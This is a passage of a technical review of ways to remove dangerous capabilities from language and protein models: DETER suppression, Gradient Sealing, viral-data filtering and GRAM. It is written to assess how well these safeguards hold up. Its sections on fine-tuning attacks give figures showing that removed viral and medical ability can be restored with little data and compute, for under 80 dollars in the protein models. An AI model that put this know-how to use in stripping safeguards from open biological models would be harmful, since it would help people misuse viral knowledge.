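The benefit depends on suppressing the subject during pretraining. The researchers also tried gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining a 521-million-parameter model. That model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as the filtered model, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

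The damage to other abilities was modest. The next table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss, in nats, compared with no filtering. For exam questions, the loss is averaged over the tokens of the correct answer.

| Method | General web text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
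| RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

A rise of 0.59 nats cuts the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer by about 45 percent. Filtering alone cuts it by about 36 percent, which is most of the drop. The effect was larger in smaller models. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01 nats, twice as much as filtering did.

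### What the twentyfold figure measures

All the models reached the relearning target quickly. The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, which is about 0.01 percent of its pretraining data, or perhaps a few hundred articles. The attack took about 50 training steps and some 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern data-centre processor could complete in roughly a minute.

The filtered model needed only about two and a half steps. One more step would have lowered the ratio from 20 to about 15, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The attack also didn't need more tokens relative to pretraining as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest DETER models, the tokens needed grew fivefold while the pretraining data grew ninefold.

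The comparison also depends on the choice of target loss. Before the attack, the largest filtered model was only 0.21 nats above the target, while the DETER model was about 8 nats above. This gap can't fully explain the difference in recovery speed, because the RMU model started about 4 nats above the target and recovered almost as fast as the filtered one.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested each model on medical questions when it reached the finish line. The 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on medical exam answers was 1.37 nats above the unfiltered model's before the attack and 1.54 nats above it at the finish line, so the model had learned to predict papers without improving on the questions. At their finish lines, the DETER model was still 2.32 nats above the unfiltered model and the token-filtered model was 2.34 nats above it. A finish line based on exam answers would have required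 more training in every case and could have given a very different ratio.

Longer attacks weaken the case for choosing DETER over token filtering. The researchers continued fine-tuning their two largest models for 8 million and 16 million tokens. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout, but by the end its advantage over token filtering had disappeared at both sizes. The larger token-filtered model caught up earlier than the smaller one. These are single runs, but 16 million tokens is still a small attack compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in the Deep Ignorance experiments.

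At the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi also lowered the suppression strength from 5 to 3 and raised the share of tokens that token filtering removed from 15 to 20 percent. Both changes probably worked against DETER, so they don't explain its lead, but they make it harder to treat the rise from 13.5 to 20.4 as a scaling trend, especially since the researchers pretrained each model only once.

The tests of DETER included a search over learning rates and schedules for the attack, but not the weight rewriting that Rosati and colleagues used. Some of DETER's resistance may therefore come from how the model's weights are written, and an attacker might be able to remove that part of the resistance with little compute.

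The evidence supports a narrower claim that suppression during pretraining slows early relearning more than filtering alone does, with little loss of general ability. That could discourage a casual attacker, but it wouldn't stop someone who has a decent collection of papers on the subject.

### When and how to suppress

Starting suppression later slowed relearning further. When suppression began at the start of pretraining, the 521-million-parameter model needed 13.5 times as many tokens as the filtered model to relearn the subject. It needed 16 times as many when the same number of suppression steps began 60 percent of the way through. But the later start raised the loss on biology questions by 1.02 nats, compared with 0.70 for the earlier start.

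Starting suppression late puts the suppression steps closer together, so Glarou and Jaggi checked whether the spacing explained the result. They gave the smallest model closely spaced steps from the beginning, and it resisted relearning less than the late-start model did. They suspect that early in training a model hasn't yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppression disrupts features that both use.

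They also tried six alternatives to gradient ascent in the smallest model. One was MaxEnt's approach of pushing the model towards random guessing, and others trained it to imitate an early checkpoint of itself or a weaker model. Gradient ascent gave the most resistance to relearning for a given loss of general performance. This may be because it only makes the observed medical words less likely, without specifying what the model should predict instead.

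Suppression helped on its own but worked much better combined with filtering. Suppressing only the medical tokens within each document did somewhat less damage to biology knowledge but reduced resistance to relearning. The researchers haven't yet combined suppression with token filtering, which seems the obvious next experiment because token filtering held up well in the longer attacks.

Labelling errors could do more harm here than in ordinary filtering. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, a filter only leaves it out, but DETER may train the model against it. The experiments didn't vary the quality of the classifier. For a rarer subject, a developer might also struggle to collect a suppression set that is both pure and broad enough.

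### Gradient Sealing

Gradient Sealing, published in September 2026, edits a finished model, so it needs no new pretraining run. Li, Wang and colleagues want to keep a model from learning a forbidden subject after release, even if the model has never seen that subject.

The method relies on gates in the MLP layers of models such as Llama and Qwen. Each gate applies a function called SiLU to its input u, and the training signal that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the function's slope at u. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.05 when u is −4. A gate with a very negative input therefore barely learns, much like the copy with the small u in the two-weight example.

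To find the right gates, the researchers briefly train a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden text and see which gates' inputs rise most. They discard the copy and train the original with a penalty on those gates:

penalty = average of max(0, u − τ)²

The threshold τ is a negative number, such as −4, and the penalty stops once u falls below it. Other terms in the loss suppress answers on the forbidden subject and protect general ability.

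The main test used questions about 20 invented authors the models had never encountered. The defender trained on 200 questions and the attacker on 200 others about the same authors. The score was the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicted correctly. Gradient Sealing ranked first or second among nine defences in 34 of 36 comparisons across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

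The rankings don't show that the effect of sealing could be small or even negative. After five passes over the attack data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.0 percent with sealing and 19.6 percent without any defence. The largest model (9 billion parameters) scored 92.9 percent with sealing and 90.9 percent without. Its score fell to 45.1 percent only when the defender had trained on the attacker's exact questions, which a real defender wouldn't have.

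Another test measured whether an attack could restore dangerous knowledge to Zephyr-7B. After 125 attack steps, the sealed model scored 34.1 percent on WMDP biology, compared with 34.8 percent for RMU and 65.4 percent with no defence. The RMU score suggests the attack was too weak to be informative, since Łucki and colleagues had reversed most of RMU's effect on the same model with ten examples.

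DETER measures how much training an attacker needs to reach a fixed level of performance, while Gradient Sealing measures the level reached after a fixed amount of training. By the second measure, a model that merely starts lower can appear to learn more slowly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the sealed version's score rose from 3.4 to 5.4 percent over ten passes, and the undefended version's rose from 6.0 to 6.9 percent. The sealed version gained more than twice as much, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish slower learning. The attack also undid about 70 percent of the change in the slopes of the sealed gates.

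They did test whether the defended model could still learn something harmless, a useful check that the DETER paper lacks. After two passes of fine-tuning on economics, three sealed models each had a loss within 0.005 nats of their undefended counterpart's.

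## Viral data removed from protein language models

Some developers of open-weight biology models already filter training data as a safeguard. Their models train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and most of the removed data comes from viruses.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. Evolution tends to eliminate changes that stop a protein from working, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which changes a protein tolerates. This is useful for designing medicines, but it could also help someone alter a virus. The models are small compared with chatbots, and developers usually publish the weights so that other scientists can adapt them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological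 AI models* (2026) counts 1,196 recent models in biology, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing one, most often ESM-2. Fine-tuning is therefore a routine skill in the field, and it is also how an attacker would try to undo the removal of viral data.

### ESM3-open and Evo 2

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. The largest has 98 billion parameters, and the open version, ESM3-open, has 1.4 billion. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the open model's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

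Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Both models do worse on the excluded viruses, so the filters had some effect.

It is harder to tell with these models whether removing the data has a lasting effect. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, ran similar tests on the 7-billion-parameter version and concluded that filtering alone may not be enough. In a summary of that work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that Evo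 2's predictive ability is still too modest for reliable misuse. Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much of the missing ability fine-tuning had restored.

### Twenty-three matched models

The UK AI Security Institute and several partners, including the University of Oxford, trained the missing comparison models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public database of about 50 million proteins and others on filtered copies of it. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid.

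The filters form nested exclusion tiers, so each one removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| Tier | What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
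| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers used two narrower tiers, one for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens and one for influenza A, only to sort the test proteins. They did not train the largest models on tiers 2 and 3.

They gave the models three tests. The simplest was the training task, applied to proteins the models had not seen. A model predicts one hidden amino acid at a time, and its score is the cross-entropy loss.

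The second test compares the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of what mutations do. To score a mutation, the researchers hide the amino acid at that position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.40 and the mutant 0.02, the score is about −3, which predicts a harmful change. The researchers rank all the measured mutations of a protein by this score and compare that ranking with the laboratory ranking using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

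The third test uses a simple classifier to predict, from the model's attention layers, which pairs of amino acids touch when the protein folds. It counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

### The loss of viral ability grew with model size

This table shows the average effect of removing all viral proteins (tier 1), compared with the unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins, nats | Change in agreement with measured viral mutations |
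|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in mutation scores were statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse in models with 150 million or more parameters, and its precision fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion.

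Removing the viral data barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. Loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, and a formal equivalence test ruled out a change larger than 0.02 nats. The researchers didn't run that test on mutation scores, but agreement changed by less than 0.009. Contact prediction on these proteins improved slightly in the two largest models. Few of the text experiments separated the removed capability from the rest this cleanly, probably because most non-viral proteins have little to do with viral ones, whereas medicine and biology share much of their content.

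The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster, as in the text models of Rathi and Radford and of Roland and colleagues. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones. The largest filtered model still did better at the task than the smallest unfiltered one.

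The drop of 0.124 was also from a low starting point. On 18 of the 31 viral data sets, the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had an average correlation of only about 0.26, which the widest filter cut to 0.14. ESM-2 models do relatively poorly on viruses, and models that do better would have more ability to lose.

### Why one virus family dominates

At 3 billion parameters, a single family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the rise in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins. The unfiltered model predicted this family far better than any other, with a loss of 1.05 nats against 1.64 for the next best. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 35 percent and 19 percent for the correct amino acid. Across 30 families, filtering tended to raise loss more for those the unfiltered model predicted better, at both of the largest model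 sizes.

They don't explain why the models are so good at retroviruses, but heavy sequencing of HIV is a plausible reason. These models often perform unevenly anyway. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that viral proteins are under-represented in the training data of ESM models and that larger models improve much more on some virus families than on others.

The make-up of the test set inflates the average rise in loss. Retroviruses supplied 18 percent of the viral test proteins but only about 3 percent of the viral proteins that the tier 1 filter removed. The test sampled each group of viruses separately, so human viruses made up a far larger share of it than of the database, and bacterial viruses a far smaller one. Weighting each group by the number of its proteins removed would have lowered the average rise at 650 million parameters from 0.125 nats to at most about 0.07.

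Mutation scores show a similar imbalance. Agreement fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus data sets and by about 0.07 on average across the other 25. Retroviridae was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that agreement fell. On nine data sets from the influenza family, agreement fell by only 0.018.

The average is therefore a poor predictor of the filter's effect on any particular pathogen. A developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter. It removed the influenza proteins as intended, but the unfiltered model had apparently learned little from them that it couldn't learn from other data.

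### Families are learned mostly separately

The narrower filters let the researchers check whether removing some virus families also worsened performance on the others. At 650 million parameters, loss rose on the families that a filter removed and stayed about the same on those it kept, apart from some families with too few test proteins for a reliable estimate.

This is probably largely because different virus families often share little ancestry, so a protein from one family offers few clues about the amino acids in another family's proteins. Whether the training data includes retroviruses therefore makes little difference to how well a model predicts coronavirus proteins.

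Narrow filters raise the viral loss more per protein removed. The tier 0 filter removes 42 times as many proteins as tier 3, but at 650 million parameters it raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much, by 0.161 nats compared with 0.102 for tier 3.

The wider filters became more useful as the models grew. Removing similar proteins from other organisms too made no measurable difference at 8 million parameters, but at 3 billion it added 0.086 nats to the 0.173 from removing viral proteins alone. The larger models had evidently learned something about viruses from those similar proteins. *ViroBench* (2026), which describes a set of tests for DNA models, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with no viral sequences in its training data was still highly competitive at classifying viruses and their hosts, possibly because host genomes contain remnants of old viral infections. Classifying a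 virus is easier than predicting what a mutation does to it, but the result suggests that removing only data labeled "virus" may miss some of the data from which a model learns about viruses.

### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute that recovery took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

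| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

To convert compute into dollars, they assumed that an H100 data-centre processor runs at 34 percent of its peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. At these rates, the upper estimate of 24 exaFLOPs corresponds to about 20 hours and $79, and the lower estimate to $47. Restoring mutation prediction would cost roughly $16 to $23.

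Even these amounts may overstate the compute needed for the viruses that matter most. The table's figures for hidden amino acids come from the slowest group to recover, viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs for that group, 1.2 to 1.7 for the listed pathogens, and no more than 0.6 for influenza A and the other human viruses, which had recovered by the first check.

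Recovery was also fairly complete. In a separate collection of 45 viral mutation data sets, each recovered model scored more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model on at most two, and the largest shortfall was 0.136. When the researchers trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models further on laboratory measurements, their scores on new viral data sets were within 0.001 of each other. Recovery slightly worsened the models' predictions on non-viral proteins, but this would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

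Some of the ability returned without any viral data. After training only on measurements from non-viral proteins, the widest-filtered model's agreement on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, harmless Wikipedia text restored nothing, but the protein data was much closer to the task because it taught the model how mutations affect proteins in general. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model remained 0.091 behind.

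The cost of recovery rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence for this is thin. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model, which can explain most of the increase in the first column. The number of tokens needed may not have risen, since it was 0.9 to 1.05 billion for the smaller model and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the larger. If it stayed at that level, recovering a model the size of the largest ESM3 would cost perhaps 2,600 dollars, which a laboratory or a determined group could afford.

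The estimates leave out the skill and time an attacker needs, but those are also falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models, and that filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

### What carries over to general language models

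In text models, removing data has a stronger effect on larger models and does limited damage to other capabilities. Reassuringly, both findings also hold for protein models, which use a different kind of data and a different training task.

The low cost of recovery applies less well to other kinds of models, because proteins are an easy case for both the developer and the attacker. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can find the viral ones without training a classifier, and an attacker can download the same ones already sorted. Maiwald and colleagues therefore leave the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates. Someone trying to restore a chatbot's knowledge of a rare laboratory technique may have to search through many papers, and some of the know-how may never have been published.

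The near-independence of virus families probably doesn't carry over to general language models either, because they may be able to infer missing knowledge from related subjects or from the prompt. The protein models in the study do nothing like this. But some other protein models look up related sequences while making a prediction, and the researchers suspect that filtering would be less effective for those.

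The study also covers only one architecture, with one pretraining run for each combination of size and filter. Its significance tests show that an effect is consistent across many proteins or data sets, but not how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the same model. The trend is steady over five sizes, so chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, though it could have affected the exact numbers.

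Shorter training probably made the filter look weaker than it would be in practice. The models trained for 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000. At 650 million parameters, the gap in viral loss between the tier 0 and unfiltered models grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 at the end of training, and it was still growing.

None of the scores measures harm. Making a dangerous virus takes more than better predictions of which mutations a viral protein tolerates, and there is no accepted way to convert a correlation of 0.26 or 0.14 into a level of risk. The researchers tested only ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, which worked and cost 79 dollars. They did not look for cheaper attacks, which may exist.

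### Controlling access to the data and the models

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard". They suggest that developers and governments may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the missing ability.

They find their results encouraging for data control. If models need sequences from a virus family to perform well on it, withholding those sequences should keep an attacker's model weak on that family, even if the attacker has plenty of data on other viruses. Restrictions could then be narrow and leave most virus research unaffected. But the supporting evidence comes from models of up to 650 million parameters, and the growing value of the tier 0 filter suggests that larger models may learn more from related proteins.

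Data control also comes too late for most known viruses, whose sequences are already in public databases. It could still work for new data, such as unpublished measurements of how mutations change a pathogen's behaviour, because these are expensive to produce and few people have them. Vaccine researchers need the same measurements, so any restriction would have to allow them access.

Controlling the models poses a similar problem. In May 2026 Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released the weights of ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 with up to 6 billion parameters. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, describes tests for misuse before release but does not mention removing viral data. The restrictions it describes on dangerous sequences apply only to Biohub's own online platform. The original ESM-2 models are also public and were trained on viral proteins, so anyone who downloads them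 does not need to reverse any data filtering.

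## Matching compute and parameters between methods

The protein models all had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so at each size only the data differed. Different removal methods are harder to compare because they use different amounts of compute, add different numbers of parameters and train on different text. Researchers can usually hold only some of these equal, and their choice can determine which method looks best.

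### What "equal" can mean

Roland and colleagues give each method the compute of one baseline run to produce all its capability profiles. Filtering is the exception, since it gets a full run for every profile. The table counts the resources in their 800-million-parameter experiment in four ways, with one baseline run as the unit of compute:

| Method | Training compute, one profile | Training compute, five profiles | Parameters active with one subject on | Parameters stored for five profiles |
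|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 5 | 800 million | 4.0 billion |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 800 million | 4.0 billion |
| MaxEnt | 1 | 1 | 800 million | 4.0 billion |
| LoRA branching | 1 | 1 | 849 million | 1.0 billion |
| GRAM | 1 | 1 | 849 million | 1.0 billion |

When each profile got a full training run, the filtered models had the best general performance, with a compute ratio of 0.99 against GRAM's 0.96. If the five filtered models shared one run's compute, each could train for only a fifth as long. Nobody ran that version, but the compute ratio measures progress along the baseline's training run, so models of the same size would probably score only a little above 0.2, which would rank filtering last.

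MaxEnt gets extra compute in this comparison, since it starts from the finished baseline and trains for another 2,000 steps per profile, or 10,000 steps for all five. The baseline took about 23,500 steps, so unlearning would add more than 40 percent to the compute if its batches were as large as the pretraining ones. Unlearning batches are usually much smaller, and if that is true here, the extra compute is minor.

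### Charging GRAM for its modules

GRAM's modules add computation whenever they are on. Roland and colleagues compensate by training GRAM on slightly less text. They approximate compute as the number of tokens times the number of active parameters:

baseline compute = L × P

GRAM compute = L₁ × P_core + L₂ × (P_core + P_module)

λ = baseline compute / GRAM compute

The baseline has P parameters and processes L tokens in its run. GRAM would process L₁ tokens with only the core on and L₂ tokens with a module on as well. Multiplying both L₁ and L₂ by λ makes the total compute equal to the baseline's and leaves the mixture of text unchanged.

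In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters. The four special subjects make up about 1 percent of the data, but GRAM samples them at three or four times that rate, so they fill about 3.2 percent of training. GRAM also switches on a random module for a fifth of the general text, which adds another 19.4 percent. A module is therefore active on between 22 and 23 percent of tokens:

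average active parameters = 800 million + 0.226 × 49.2 million ≈ 811 million

λ = 800 / 811 ≈ 0.986

GRAM's training run becomes about 1.4 percent shorter, losing some 220 million of 16.2 billion tokens. If all four modules were on for every token, the run would have to be a fifth shorter.

The adjustment barely affects LoRA branching. Under the published settings, the adapters train on roughly 400 million tokens in total, so the run shortens by less than 0.2 percent. The formula slightly overestimates LoRA's compute because it counts the frozen base weights in full, even though training doesn't compute gradients for them.

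### Shrinking the core or shortening the run

The experiment with children's stories matched active parameters instead. Each MLP layer in the baseline had 2,048 hidden units. Roland and colleagues cut GRAM's core to 1,856 units and gave each module 192, so the core and one module together had the same number as the baseline. All methods trained for the same number of steps.

This set-up puts GRAM at a slight disadvantage. With every module off, the GRAM model is about 6 percent smaller than the filtered model it is compared with. It also trains with every module off for nearly half of its batches, so it uses around 3 percent less compute than the baseline.

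In the larger experiment, the core kept the baseline's full 6,400 hidden units and each module added 640. A GRAM model with virology switched on is therefore about 6 percent larger than the filtered model that kept virology. By the Chinchilla formula, 6 percent more parameters and 1.4 percent less text should help about as much as 5 percent more training. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the virology module was active for only about 6 percent of GRAM's training.

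On the stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on retained subjects and filtering scored 0.96, but in the larger experiment GRAM scored 0.97 and filtering scored 0.82. The difference in size can explain at most a third of GRAM's lead there. The rest has more to do with sampling and batching, discussed below.

Roland and colleagues used a third arrangement when they removed half of the labels. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, so modules of the usual size would have forced them to cut training by about a tenth. They shrank the core to 95 percent of the baseline's MLP and each of the four modules to 1.25 percent, which makes GRAM with all modules on the same size as the baseline. They found that GRAM needed this change to perform well with missing labels, so its success in that test doesn't show that the larger modules from the main experiment would work equally well.

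### Choosing the size of a LoRA adapter

The rank of a LoRA adapter is the width of its two thin matrices. A higher rank gives the adapter more parameters, so a researcher could make LoRA look better or worse through the choice of rank. Roland and colleagues set the rank so that each adapter has as many parameters as one GRAM module.

In each transformer block, a GRAM module has one matrix leading into its hidden units, another leading out, and two sets of biases. A LoRA adapter of rank r changes the two large matrices of the MLP layer and leaves the attention layer alone. If d is the length of a token's representation, m the number of hidden units in the MLP and k the number in the module, the counts are:

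GRAM module = 2dk + k + d

LoRA adapter = 2r(d + m)

Setting them equal gives r = (2dk + k + d) / (2(d + m)). For the 800-million-parameter model:

r = (2 × 1,600 × 640 + 640 + 1,600) / (2 × (1,600 + 6,400)) = 2,050,240 / 16,000 ≈ 128

Each block therefore gets about 2.05 million extra parameters per subject under either method, or 49.2 million over 24 blocks.

An equal number of parameters doesn't guarantee an equal ability to learn. A GRAM module is a small network with hidden units, whereas an adapter can only shift the existing matrices in a limited number of directions. Earlier research on LoRA suggests that adapters fall behind when they have a lot to learn. Here each adapter had little to learn, because its subject supplied only about 40 million tokens of text, fewer than the adapter had parameters. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this favours LoRA, which might do worse with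 more data or longer fine-tuning.

### Training procedure against module type

GRAM and LoRA branching differ in both the type of module and the way they train it. To separate the two differences, Roland and colleagues trained every combination with 100-million-parameter models:

| | Trained during pretraining, by GRAM's rules | Trained afterwards on a frozen base |
|---|---|---|
| Small MLPs | Standard GRAM | Branching with MLPs |
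| LoRA adapters | GRAM with adapters | Standard LoRA branching |

All four variants had the same compute and the same number of parameters per subject, and none oversampled the special subjects. Swapping the module type hardly changed the scores, but swapping the training procedure changed them noticeably.

The shape of GRAM's modules therefore doesn't explain its results. A developer who already has software for serving LoRA adapters could presumably train those adapters with GRAM's rules. However, the experiment covered only one small model size and didn't test the two situations in which GRAM clearly beat LoRA, namely switching on several modules together and training with half the labels missing. The training procedure is more likely than module shape to have caused those advantages too, but the experiment can't confirm it.

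### The fivefold saving

GRAM's fivefold saving over filtering depends on wanting five profiles, because filtering needs a new pretraining run for each one.

A developer who wants a public model without virology and an internal model with everything needs two filtered runs, so GRAM would halve the compute. It would save no compute if the developer wanted only the public model. Filtering would then be the better choice if the labels are good, because it is simpler and leaves no knowledge of the unwanted documents in the core. The reason to use GRAM for a single profile is its performance when labels are missing.

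LoRA branching and full fine-tuning save as much training compute as GRAM. In the full fine-tuning comparison, the training steps for the shared base model and all the branches add up to the same number as one baseline run. Storing and serving a separate copy for each profile is still expensive if some profiles have few users.

GRAM takes more compute to run than a filtered model, about 6 percent more per token with one module on and about 25 percent more with all four on. At two operations per parameter, one active module adds about 98 million operations per token. At that rate, the extra compute would equal the compute saved by avoiding four pretraining runs once the developer had served roughly 200 times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Only requests that use a module count towards that total, so GRAM would probably still use less compute overall for most developers.

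### Sampling the special subjects more often

Two methods can use equal compute but train on different amounts of text about the special subjects. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, GRAM sampled these subjects more often than normal. The filtered models did not, and LoRA branching did so only for Lisp, which it sampled at twice the normal rate.

GRAM's extra sampling replaces general text in about 2 percent of training, which should reduce its general performance very little. GRAM trained on the equivalent of about 120 million tokens of virology papers, while the filtered model trained on 40 million. The extra tokens are mostly repeats of the same papers, so they help less than new ones would, but they probably still raise GRAM's virology score.

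Roland and colleagues say a technical choice lowered GRAM's performance on retained subjects, so they raised the sampling rate to bring it close to filtering's. The similarity on retained subjects is therefore partly a result of tuning. They didn't adjust removal in the same way, so the similar scores on forgotten subjects are better evidence that the methods behave alike.

### How gradient accumulation changed the scores

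Each weight update in the 800-million-parameter model used 672 passages of text, too many to process at once. The training program therefore used gradient accumulation: it split the passages into seven smaller groups, added up the gradients from all seven, and updated the weights once.

With uniform accumulation, all the groups in an update contain the same kind of text. Virology makes up 0.25 percent of the data, so at its normal rate about one update in 400 would consist entirely of virology and the rest would contain none. With mixed accumulation, each update contains several kinds of text in roughly their usual proportions.

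Mixed accumulation is harder to combine with GRAM. If the program adds up all the gradients, a virology module also receives gradients from general text that shouldn't change it, and the program can't separate them afterwards. The researchers therefore froze each module while the program processed groups that shouldn't update it. A frozen module still contributes to the prediction but collects no gradient from those groups.

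They compared the two versions in models with 200 million parameters, without any extra sampling of the special subjects. All scores are relative to the baseline trained with mixed accumulation:

| Method | Accumulation | Core | Retain | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Uniform | 0.95 | 0.76 | n/a |
| Baseline | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | n/a |
| GRAM | Uniform | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
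| LoRA branching | Uniform | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| LoRA branching | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

On retained subjects, LoRA scores higher than GRAM with uniform accumulation (0.83 to 0.75) but lower with mixed accumulation (0.90 to 1.11). The methods, model size and compute were the same in both comparisons. Each number comes from a single run, but GRAM's change of 0.36 is too large to dismiss as noise.

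Roland and colleagues suspect that general text diluted the small signal that each GRAM module gets from its own subject. That may explain part of the change, but the baseline, which has no modules, also lost 0.24 under uniform accumulation. Any model that learns a rare subject during pretraining seems to learn it less well when the subject is concentrated into a few updates.

This matters for the main comparison because the 800-million-parameter models used uniform accumulation, while the baselines in the scaling experiments always used mixed accumulation. The filtered models' score of 0.82 on retained subjects may therefore be low mostly because of how the program grouped their text. GRAM's text was grouped the same way, but GRAM also had three or four times as much exposure to the special subjects. Roland and colleagues credit GRAM's lead partly to learning from all four subjects together.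 That could be right, but GRAM had no lead in the stories experiment, where it used mixed accumulation and no extra sampling. They expect uniform accumulation to have had only a small effect at 800 million parameters, because the effect grows with the number of groups per update and these runs used few.

The change also explains why GRAM's virology score rose well above the trend in the largest model, which has 5 billion parameters. The researchers switched GRAM to mixed accumulation at that size but did not lower the sampling rate that had compensated for uniform accumulation. They now think GRAM could match filtering without extra sampling, and that a properly adjusted 5-billion-parameter model would have scored about the same as filtering and LoRA.

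### Tuning and repeated runs

A method can also outperform others because its developers put more effort into tuning its settings. Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by training ordinary baselines at four sizes, from 50 to 400 million parameters. They tried 12 combinations at each size with three random seeds, for 144 runs in total. They then fitted curves to the best settings and used the curves to set the learning rate and batch size for every method's pretraining, including at sizes they hadn't searched.

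Reusing the baseline's best settings for every method saves compute and looks even-handed, but GRAM might do better with different ones. Filtered models are ordinary transformers trained on nearly the same data as the baseline, so its settings should suit them almost perfectly. The researchers argue that GRAM's core is identical to the baseline's MLP and dominates training. That argument is reasonable for general performance but less convincing for GRAM's small modules.

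Each method also had its own settings to tune. On the children's stories, the researchers explored GRAM's two routing probabilities and LoRA's mixture of general and special text. For MaxEnt, they ran an automated search for the learning rate and retain weight separately for each profile. MaxEnt therefore received more individual tuning than GRAM, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain its poor resistance to fine-tuning.

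At 2 and 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues ran each method once and compared them with only one baseline. If that baseline happened to turn out well, the ratios for GRAM, LoRA and filtering would all fall. The close agreement among the ratios at these sizes is therefore more trustworthy than the small differences from one size to the next.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated their fine-tuning attacks with three seeds but pretrained each model only once. Their reported spread therefore includes variation between attack runs but not variation between pretraining runs, which could be larger.

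### Equal steps and equal text

Filtering also raises the question of how to use the training time that the removed text would have taken. If a filter removes a share f of the text and the filtered model still trains for as many steps as the unfiltered one, the remaining subjects get 1/(1 − f) times as much training.

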